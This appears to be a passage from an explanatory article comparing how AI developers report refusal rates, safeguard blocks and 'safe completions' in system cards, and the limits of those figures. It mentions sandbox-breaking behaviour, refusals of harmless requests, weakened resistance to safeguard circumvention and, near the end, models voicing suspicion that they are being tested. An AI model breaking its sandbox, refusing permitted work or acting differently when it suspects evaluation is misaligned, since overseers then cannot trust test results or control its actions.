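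Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer of those blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, so a block is not quite a refusal either.

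A fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks, or a change in what users ask. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would favour the first explanation. To check this, an outsider would need the classifiers' separate error rates on harmful and harmless requests.

OpenAI organises its results differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section called "Safe Completions", with headings for challenging prompts, users under 18 and agents. OpenAI introduced the term with GPT-5 in 2025 for replies that help as far as its safety rules allow, instead of either answering fully or refusing. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, uses the same headings.

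A score for safe completions suits a model that often gives partial help, since it doesn't penalise the model for saying something useful. But it isn't a refusal rate, and it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests. Challenging prompts help avoid a ceiling effect, but a failure rate on prompts that developers chose for their difficulty is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

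In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to their system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models were less resistant than before to attempts to get around their safeguards. If the adjustment made the models refuse more readily, it could also have made them refuse more harmless requests. Checking this requires results from before and after the change on harmless requests that resemble the high-risk ones.

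Published rates are most useful for comparing two models from the same developer on the same test, and much less useful for comparing models from different companies. Ulurmak and Kurban note that organisations use different test procedures and judges and allow different numbers of attempts. They found no safety test that all the organisations apply in the same way. If Anthropic reports 98% and OpenAI 95%, the difference may come entirely from the requests each company chose.

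Even an accurate refusal rate describes only how a model behaves during testing. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion that they were in a test more frequently than earlier Claude models of recent date. In Anthropic's view, test results are therefore a less certain guide to how the two will behave in real use. The card that Mowshowitz quotes also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.
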